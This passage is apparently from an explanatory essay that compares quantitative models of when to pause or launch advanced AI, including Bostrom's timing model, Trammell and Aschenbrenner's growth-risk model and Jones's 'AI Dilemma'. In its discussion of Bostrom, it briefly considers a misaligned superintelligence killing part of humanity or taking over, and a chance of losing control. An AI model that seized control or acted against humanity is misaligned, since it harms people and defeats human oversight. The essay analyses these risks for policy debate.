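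Lifland supports the waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The disagreement is largely about λ, the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk. To halve the transition risk in two years, safety work would have to remove about 29% of the remaining risk each year. At 10% a year, two years of work would only reduce a 50% risk to 41%. Lifland also notes that the United States' lead over China is far shorter than the many years needed, and infers that a sufficient slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations, and would resume it only if they failed, as slowly as competition allowed.

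Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, goes further, comparing the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough, and that the 14-day offer is more like slowing to 85. The comparison is apt if nobody can see the edge, since slowing down then helps little, but less apt if slowing down gives the driver time to look, as Amodei claims.

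Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because a few months of delay help only if the work done in them succeeds. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build AI first and would sacrifice great benefits, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

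### How a pause could backfire

The calculations so far treat delay as something people can choose. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make matters worse. Many of them would raise the transition risk. Work might continue in secret or move to less careful countries. An exemption for national security might move the work into military hands, with less openness and perhaps worse alignment research. Badly written rules might add paperwork without improving safety.

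The danger that a pause backfires can outweigh the background risk. Suppose that a two-year pause lowers the transition risk from 20% to 16% if it works and raises it to 30% if it backfires. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the pause is worth trying if the chance of backfiring is below about 27%. Each percentage point added to that chance reduces the probability of success by 0.14 points, almost as much as two years of background risk. For short delays, how well the pause works matters far more than how long the time of perils lasts.

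Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause on AI development. When the pause ended, companies could use the accumulated computing power all at once, and capabilities would jump before society had adapted to weaker systems. McAleese worries that cheap hardware would also let many more groups build superintelligence, including small ones with no safety staff and, in the worst case, anyone with a personal computer.

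One reply is to slow hardware progress as well, as he suggests, but this would be difficult because chip makers have strong reasons to keep improving their products. Another is to slow development without stopping it. Amodei says in his first essay that pacing does not mean halting training, so society would keep gaining experience with new systems, and less unused computing power would build up.

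The objection from rivalry between states is harder to answer. Bostrom warns that a push for a pause could advertise AI's strategic importance, and that parties to an agreement could cheat or accuse one another of cheating. There is some sign of this already. Alberto reports in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's plan probably invited that reading because, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, it pairs the slowdown with limits on sales of advanced chips to China, so that China cannot overtake the United States. But the two countries were competing before anyone proposed a pause, and an agreement with inspections might reduce the danger even if neither side trusted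 the other.

Delay also leaves the world exposed to existing weaker AI and other dangers without a more advanced system to help. The model already includes this exposure as background risk, although the right figure may be higher than today's. If near-superintelligent systems made biological weapons or war more likely, and raised the existential risk to 1% a year, a two-year pause at a transition risk of 20% would lower the overall chance of survival by about 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.16. The pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the transition risk by 4 points, but a decade-long pause would need to lower it by about 8.

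Several items on the list concern politics. If people call for a pause too early, or are ignored and no disaster follows, the public may dismiss later warnings. Companies may unite against safety researchers, and some campaigners may turn violent. These are reasons to choose the timing and wording carefully, but most of them apply to any public warning about AI, including one that asks only for more research. Bostrom also grants that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by making funding for safety research look like an acceptable compromise. The industry's response in 2026 was not hostile, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development.

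The most damaging outcome in Binder's model is a pause that never ends. The same two-year pause would lower the transition risk from 20% to 16%, but a 5% chance of it becoming permanent would cancel that benefit if permanently abandoning AI meant certain catastrophe in the long run. Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Decision-makers might postpone the launch each time the date came round, as a swimmer who dreads cold water keeps putting off the plunge. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, except where one dominant actor or a single international body controlled the timing.

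This objection relies on the strongest version of the time-of-perils argument, in which humanity has no other way to become safe. If humanity had an even chance of reaching safety without AI, the tolerable chance of a permanent ban would rise from under 5% to about 11%. A pause that lasted much longer than intended, but did end, might do no harm. If the transition risk fell each year by only 1% of its current level, it would drop from 20% to about 7% over a century, and humanity's chance of getting through would be 83.8%, the same as with the two-year pause that worked as planned.

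Which of these dangers matter most depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | How long it could last | Dangers he sees |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | Until a rival catches up, currently a few months at most | Few, but little time gained |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Longer, perhaps longer than it should | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, abuse of power by the government |
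| States agree on a prohibition | Possibly forever | Covert programmes if enforcement is weak, global tyranny if it is strong |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading project, once its system is finished, relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. Whether it gives enough time depends on how fast safety work goes at that stage. If researchers could cut a 20% risk to 15% in three months of testing the finished system, the pause would reduce risk more than a two-year slowdown that lowered it by a tenth each year, to about 16%. If American and Chinese projects were level, neither could stop alone without falling behind. For that case, Bostrom suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres are idle.

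## Economic models of growth, speed and extinction risk

The calculations about waiting vary only the date of advanced AI. Some economists have studied the speed of technological progress as a whole and concluded that faster progress usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely. The main work is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who writes about superintelligence. It begins with a model in which nobody does anything about the danger, then adds a government that pays to reduce it.

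### Moving faster through dangerous levels

In the model without policy, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on the world's level of technology. Each level includes both dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases and making vaccines. Technology passes through each level once as it advances. The total risk is therefore the sum, over all levels, of the yearly risk at each level times the years humanity spends there. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level without changing its yearly risk.

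Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe for 50 years, then 0.3% for another 50, and no risk afterwards. The total chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends only 25 years at each level, and the chance falls to about 9.5%.

People living through the faster version might well think it a mistake, because they would reach the more dangerous level 25 years early and their chance of a catastrophe in the first fifty years would be 9.5% instead of 4.9%. The benefit comes in the following fifty years, when they are already safe. Someone who looks only fifty years ahead should therefore want slower progress. In slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

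The benefit also requires yearly risk to fall toward zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, with or without a temporary speed-up. A permanent halt also makes catastrophe certain in this model, because the yearly risk then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might have been much lower then, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century. After enough repetitions, a catastrophe would presumably happen.

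### When progress brings the end closer

Even if catastrophe is certain, the speed of technological progress can change when it happens. Suppose the world could stop at a level of technology with a yearly risk of 0.01%, or advance quickly to one where the risk stays at 0.5% forever. Humanity would last 10,000 years on average in the first case and about 200 in the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can shorten civilisation's expected life in this way.

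Ord examined the same problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, culture and moral norms one year ahead of where they would have been. If humanity ends at a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, this replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the quality of life of the final period, which could be much higher. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through an invention that leads to extinction soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year at today's quality of life without gaining a later one.

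He doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He argues that even strong historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives cannot show that more of it would be good, because that also depends on what will eventually end humanity. He thinks economists have mostly missed this problem because their models let progress continue forever or give less weight to future wellbeing.

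The two accounts differ greatly in how much is at stake. If humanity is in a time of perils with a yearly risk of 0.1%, and would last another million years after surviving it, skipping one dangerous year gains up to about 1,000 years in expectation. If progress inevitably leads to humanity's end, skipping a year loses one year. Someone unsure which account is right might therefore favour speed, unless speeding up could also make a catastrophe more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe conditions under which speeding up would have that effect.

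### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model without policy gives no reason to expect the risk to fall, and they concede that hoping it will may look naive if technology has raised the risk so far. In their second model, people spend more on safety as they get richer, which gives a reason to expect a decline.

In this model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, through bans on risky production methods or spending on things like pandemic detection. Let *A* be the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume, and let *x* be the share it actually consumes. The yearly risk is

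a constant × *A*^α × *x*^β.

The exponents α and β show how strongly the risk responds to technology and to the share consumed. Three conditions apply:

- α is above zero, so technology makes the world more dangerous if people keep consuming the same share of what they could.
- β is greater than α, so the risk falls if people keep their consumption constant and put all the gains from new technology into safety.
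- β is above one, so each further sacrifice for safety reduces the risk by less than the one before.

With α at 1 and β at 2, the values in the paper's main example, doubling technology doubles the risk if the share consumed stays the same. If the amount consumed stays the same instead, the share halves and so does the risk. Giving up the first tenth of potential consumption cuts the risk by 19%, and giving up the next tenth cuts it by another 17% of its original level.

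While people are poor, extra consumption is urgent, and the planner accepts new technologies without spending anything on safety. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less and their lives become more valuable to them, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the theory that pollution rises and later falls as countries get richer. Expecting faster growth also makes people more careful today, since they have a better future to lose.

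The planner need not care much about the distant future, but the outcome depends on the risk aversion described earlier, written as γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing has an upper limit. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, the planner never cuts the risk fast enough, and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, in line with common estimates.

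Their simulation treats 1949 as the first year in which superpowers could have fought a nuclear war. In the simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from today onward. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation is an illustration, not a forecast.

In the simulation, the annual risk declines in the long run by only about 0.4% of its value each year, so it takes about 1,800 years after the peak to reach one in a million. The model can explain why a time of perils might end, but with these inputs that would take many centuries. Someone who expects AI to bring safety within decades needs a different mechanism.

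### Objections to the safety model

Aschenbrenner published the first version of this argument alone in 2020. Thorstad considers it the best argument for the time-of-perils hypothesis, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum digest of his paper. But he objects that risk in that version comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society could limit its consumption and still discover how to make a dangerous pathogen.

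In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made risk rise with technology, and they believe this answers the criticism. It answers only part of it, because the condition that β exceeds α still means that people can always give up enough consumption to offset new dangers. Someone who thinks that no amount of spending could offset the knowledge of how to make a very destructive weapon would reject that condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that without it, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

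Another objection is that no single planner runs the world. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of a 2019 draft, argued that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. A rich country may build more weapons because it values its citizens' lives very highly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on existential risk even by ordinary economic standards, but reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich and careful sooner.

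AI might break the link between wealth and safety altogether. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes an AI-run economy in which people might permanently set the systems' values before realising that growth raises extinction risk. The systems might then underestimate the danger and never spend enough to reduce it. The model linking wealth to safety depends on people being able to change their priorities as they get richer.

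### Why the case for speed does not cover the AI gamble

These results hold only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. On their own, these measures cut the yearly risk to a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. If technology less than doubles over the same period, the yearly risk more than halves, and humanity may survive forever. If faster progress makes technology more than double, the yearly risk falls too slowly, and a catastrophe becomes certain. Something similar could happen if companies sped up AI while alignment research, legislation and treaties moved at their usual pace.

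The results are also weaker for transition risk. Suppose technology advances through a series of experiments, each with some chance of destroying the world. Doubling the pace halves the time the experiments take. If it also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, as in an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones that resembles Russian roulette. If it quadruples the yearly risk, because simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, the total risk doubles.

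Safety spending can strengthen the case for speed, since one safety measure may cover many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people from every biology laboratory at once, while each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates this advantage, and they describe the overall effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous. If all risk were transition risk, stopping completely would be safest.

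In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth lowers state risk but can raise transition risk, so the safest rate may be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM, a business newsletter, takes this as a reason to prefer steering technological development to slowing it. But technology as a whole can still grow during a long delay to one especially dangerous technology.

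The newsletter article *AI acceleration*, by Faster, please!, suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. It gives the example of a safe path to AI that takes ten steps, and argues that taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI risk. This is true if the danger comes from the time spent living with half-finished systems. If each step instead carries a 2% chance of losing control, the total risk is about 18% at either speed, and the slower path gives researchers more time to make later steps safer.

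In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a modest speed-up justifies little one-time risk. They calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%. If the leap required building a risky AI system, it would be worth a transition risk of at most about 1.1%. Permanently doubling the growth rate would roughly halve the total risk and justify a transition risk of about 19%, or somewhat more if the better prospects also led people to spend more on safety. Even perfect safety from tomorrow would justify no more than 35%. These limits are far below the 90% or more that the break-even formula can give, because in this model humanity has a good chance of becoming safe without taking that risk.

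The authors also say that their argument is not an objection to regulating risky technologies. One of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing about strict regulation sooner.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Jones asks how much risk people should accept for the wealth AI might bring, leaving other existential risks aside. His results appear in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, and a 2024 journal version, *The AI Dilemma*.

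In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries the same chance of human extinction. A planner decides how many years to run it. An extra year is worth the risk as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the average American today, who consumes about $40,000 a year and behaves as if a year of life were worth about $250,000. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, which is less than 6, so the planner never turns the AI on.

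If the risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off. At γ = 1, doubling the figure from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to using no AI at all.

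The same rule implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI, which a model with a single planner does not show. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption and would accept even the 2% yearly risk, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times theirs and would refuse the 1% risk.

Jones's richer model is closer to the AI gamble, because people either deploy AI permanently or never deploy it, and they face the whole extinction risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or a singularity makes consumption infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

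| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small extinction risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling and well-off people are already fairly close to it. Longer lives don't diminish in value the way extra consumption does, and Jones says they are measured in the same units as extinction risk.

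The figures near 25% come from the following calculation. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1%, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%. The value of a constant stream of wellbeing is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so the gain from longer lives alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. The break-even formula for background risk, 1 − *s*/*r*, has the same structure.

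Giving the future more weight raises the tolerated risk if AI saves lives and lowers it if AI doesn't. In one calculation, Jones lowers the discount rate enough to bring the totals to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The tolerated risk for a singularity then rises to about 91% at γ of 2 or 3. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the same change lowers the tolerated risk to 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3. The 91% figure is partly due to population growth, since a constant birth rate and fewer deaths add more people every year. In another example, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%.

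Nobody in Jones's model faces extinction without AI, so his planner has no time of perils to escape. Adding a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which AI would remove completely, raises the total discount rate without AI from 2% to 2.1%. The planner would then accept a transition risk of about 4.8% to escape the background risk, almost exactly what Jones finds for 10% growth at γ = 2. At ordinary discount rates, then, ending the time of perils justifies a small risk, much smaller than the risk that longer lives justify.

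Jones notes that he leaves out safety investment and the option of waiting. His planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

### Adding growth without AI, and pauses

Houlden (2024) tests the effect of some of these omissions in *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of Jones's paper. The model lets the economy grow by 2% a year when AI is off and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. With γ close to 1, growth of 10% a year with AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, the planner no longer uses AI at all. Ordinary growth makes less difference when AI brings growth much faster than 10%.

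He then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30% afterwards. The downside of the pause is that it delays this growth, whereas in Binder's model the downside comes from the background risk. The pause makes people better off only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When it makes people worse off, the loss is typically around 0.4%.

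The result depends on γ because γ determines how long people will use the AI. By Jones's rule, a planner with γ at 2 would run an AI with 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk for only about five years. Cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 points over those five years reduces total extinction risk by about half a percentage point. A planner with γ close to 1 would run the AI for more than sixty years, so the same cut would reduce total risk far more. A pause therefore looks least useful to the planner who is most cautious about AI, because that planner would run it for the shortest time.

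Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if safety work lowers the yearly risk by 10% or 20% of its current level each year. The original results favoured a pause only when safety work was fast and either γ or the discount rate was low. One of these pauses lasted 13 years and cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. But in August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had wrongly settled on pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds pauses worthwhile for some additional parameter values, so the original table probably understates the case for pausing. He left that table in place, but its results against pausing are unreliable.

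He cautions against taking any of the numbers literally. He also thinks a pause may have extra value when nobody knows how dangerous AI is, because it gives people time to find out.

### The rate of peril at which science stops paying

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy applies the same kind of comparison to scientific research as a whole. He asks how dangerous new technology would have to be for funding science to do more harm than good.

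Jones's assumptions can illustrate how such a threshold depends on the weight people give the future. Suppose γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and consumption grows by 2% a year. If an extra year's worth of research brings all later growth forward by a year, the research is worthwhile as long as it adds less extinction risk than the following levels. These are illustrative calculations, not Clancy's estimates.

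| Yearly discount rate | Break-even extinction risk from a year's worth of research |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.014% |
| 0.01% | 0.0014% |

The threshold for acceptable risk falls as people give the future more weight, because the benefit of earlier growth shrinks once everyone is rich, while extinction is permanent. Ord's estimates imply a yearly risk of about 0.09% from all sources except AI. If each year's worth of research added that much risk, funding it would be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. The superforecasters' estimate of about 0.008% would be acceptable at both rates.

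But the risk that research adds may be much lower than the yearly risk. If a discovery is coming anyway, another year of research may only make its dangers arrive sooner. Clancy also discusses Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper and says that economic models in which societies come to prefer safety over growth seem consistent with the data.

Both Clancy and Ord consider speeding up some kinds of progress and delaying others. Clancy thinks several years of this could be quite valuable if AI capable of transforming society is close. Ord points out that if speeding up everything is harmful but speeding up some parts is good, then speeding up the rest is probably even worse than speeding up everything, a conclusion that supporters of progress may dislike. He suggests that the parts worth advancing may be moral and institutional, and that it may even be right to delay scientific, technological and economic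 progress.

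## The version of the argument for people alive today

Jones's planner would accept a large extinction risk for longer lives but only a small one to escape the time of perils. Bostrom takes this idea much further in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks what timing would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. Each of these people will almost certainly die within decades even if humanity survives, and superintelligence might postpone most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

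### A patient who will die without surgery

Some writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people who refuse to play are not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares it to bypass surgery for a heart patient who would otherwise expect to live only a few more months. Without surgery, the patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health.

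The comparison to surgery fits individuals better than it fits humanity. If eight billion people had separate operations with a 50% death rate, about four billion would survive, whereas launching a superintelligence with a 50% chance of killing everyone could leave no survivors. Bostrom's model treats the two cases as equal because the average remaining lifespan is the same in both.

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, the average becomes 1,400 years, and if it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

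(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that everyone dies, so the cut-off is about 97%. This is the break-even formula 1 − *s*/*r* with individual death rates in place of existential risk.

Bostrom got the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. That estimate is slightly low, since people who have reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but the cut-off would still be 96% with 50 years left. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that death rate would live about 1,400 more years on average. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

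The cut-off is much lower if AI adds only 20 years, which might happen if ageing itself proved untreatable. The table also shows Bostrom's figures for cases where life after AI is better as well as longer.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but even a modest chance of the first keeps the cut-off high. If a successful launch had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the cut-off would be 77%. With a 1% chance, it would still be 25%. The possible gain is large enough to make up for its low probability, as it is in the calculations about humanity's long future.

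These percentages are chances that everyone dies. The chance that a superintelligence is misaligned may be higher, because a misaligned system might not kill everyone. Bostrom says that people might therefore tolerate a higher chance of misalignment, possibly up to 100%. If a misaligned system killed half of humanity on average, and the survivors got the full 1,400 years, even certain misalignment would raise life expectancy. But survivors of an AI takeover might well not get the long lives or any say in how they lived.

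### How long to wait for safer AI

The fuller models let people wait while safety work lowers the risk. If λ is the rate of safety progress and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + λ).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's model gives a launch point of about 19%. Binder's model, which counts only humanity's survival, gives about 1% with the same rate of progress and a background risk of 0.1% a year. Bostrom's figure is higher because individuals in his model die at a rate of about 2.5% a year, 25 times that background risk, so they lose far more by waiting.

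Suppose the risk of launching advanced AI is 50% today. Under the model, the best choice is to wait 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people now alive would die in that time, but the risk would fall to 19%. The average person's expected remaining life would rise from 700 years to about 910.

Waits are longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. With a starting risk of 50%, the model recommends launching at once if progress is 1% a year or less, waiting 9.4 years if it is 10%, and waiting 3.9 years if it is 50%. Fast progress soon finishes the job, and slow progress gains less than people lose by dying in the meantime. If there is no progress at all, the model recommends an immediate launch even at a risk of 95%. (The wait of 14.3 years that Bostrom lists for a 95% risk and 1% progress looks like a misprint, since his formula gives about 31 years.)

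Three additions change the recommended delay. The table uses a rate of safety progress of 10% a year, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
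| Moderate aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years count as about 33 years and the 40 years as about 18. The cut-off for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%, so the 97% figure depends on giving the year 3000 the same weight as next year. Discounting also produces some very long waits when safety work is slow. At a starting risk of 80% and progress of 0.1% a year, it changes the recommendation from launching at once to waiting 612 years. Nobody alive today would live that long, so for them the model in effect recommends never launching.

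The better life after AI would be, the less time people should wait for it, but only up to a point. With 10% safety progress a year and 3% discounting, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life after AI would be infinitely good, because a short wait makes them more likely to reach it. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because more impatient people are less willing to put off the better life. For example, if life after AI is twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

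Most people value their next ten years more than ten extra years a millennium from now. Bostrom represents this risk aversion with a curve that health economists have fitted to people's choices about length of life, which has a γ of 0.26. (This γ applies to total years of life, so it isn't comparable to the values of 1 to 3 that Jones uses for consumption.) A person with this γ who didn't discount future years would gamble their life for a doubled lifespan only if the risk of death were below 40%, which is probably still bolder than most people are. In the model, risk aversion lengthens the waits by a year or two and lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 21%.

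### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system, and he represents it by dividing the time after AGI becomes available into four stages. In his example, safety work reduces risk by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year from then on. A starting risk of 50% would fall to about 35% by the end of the first stage, 26% by the end of the second and 20% by the end of the third.

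The recommended pauses tend to end just as one of these stages does, because the benefit of further waiting drops at that point. If AGI were available today, with 3% discounting, moderate risk aversion and a life after AI twice as good, the recommended pause in the model would be zero at a 1% risk, four months at 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. These numbers depend on guesses about the stages. The pauses would be longer if the period of rapid progress lasted three years instead of about one.

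Bostrom then extends the model so that people can also speed up the development of AGI. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years to build, the risk today is 50%, and safety work would remove 5% of the risk each year until AGI is built. The best policy in the model is then to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launch. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

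The policy looks much worse for humanity's survival. Launching after 1.3 years carries a risk of about 26%, compared with about 16% if people let the ten years pass and then took the same pause. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, those ten years would add only about one percentage point to the chance of an existential catastrophe, so speeding up would raise the total risk by about nine points. The policy is still optimal in the model because about 22% of the people now alive would die during the ten years.

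### If death rates change

The harm from waiting depends on how many people would die in the meantime, and weaker AI systems could change that number before anyone launches a superintelligence. They might raise it by making biological weapons or war more likely, or lower it by speeding up medicine. Bostrom expects the danger to come first, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

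The table gives the recommended pause if AGI were available today, with the same four stages of safety progress.

| Death rate during the pause | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles | 3 months | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old | 5 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
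| Falls as above, with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

An expected fall in death rates also lowers the number of deaths to expect while waiting for safer AI. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could expect fewer deaths during a fifty-year wait than now occur in ten years.

Ordinary medical research might also save people alive today, without superintelligence. A commenter on the forum copy of Bostrom's paper complained that he never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is in the next few decades, although it is the most obvious alternative. Other commenters suggested cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer. But he noted that longevity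 research has been slow so far, and that very few people sign up for cryonics even though today's methods might already preserve them well enough. The paper's case for haste therefore also assumes that nothing else would help as soon.

### Testing before launch

All these models assume that people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom's next model drops this assumption and starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, each equally likely. Researchers test the system whenever safety work has reduced its risk by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk.

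These are weak tests. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so if the risks stayed the same, about six passes in a row would double the odds that a system is the safer one. The tests are better at identifying systems that are almost certain to cause disaster.

The best policy then sets the launch date in response to evidence instead of fixing it in advance. If AGI were available today, the average wait would be 1.4 years for a system whose true starting risk was 1% and 8.9 years for one whose risk was 99%. Even the safer system has to wait, because people first need evidence that it is safe. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work goes faster in the third stage, testing instead shortens the average wait from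 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch.

Testing improves the expected result in every scenario, though by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers will delay a launch when the results are bad, which a company racing its competitors might not do.

### The old, the ill and the poor

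The best launch date differs from person to person. In the model without discounting, with a starting risk of 50% and 10% safety progress a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom expects them to prefer an earlier date.

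Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, though he does not calculate by how much. People in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

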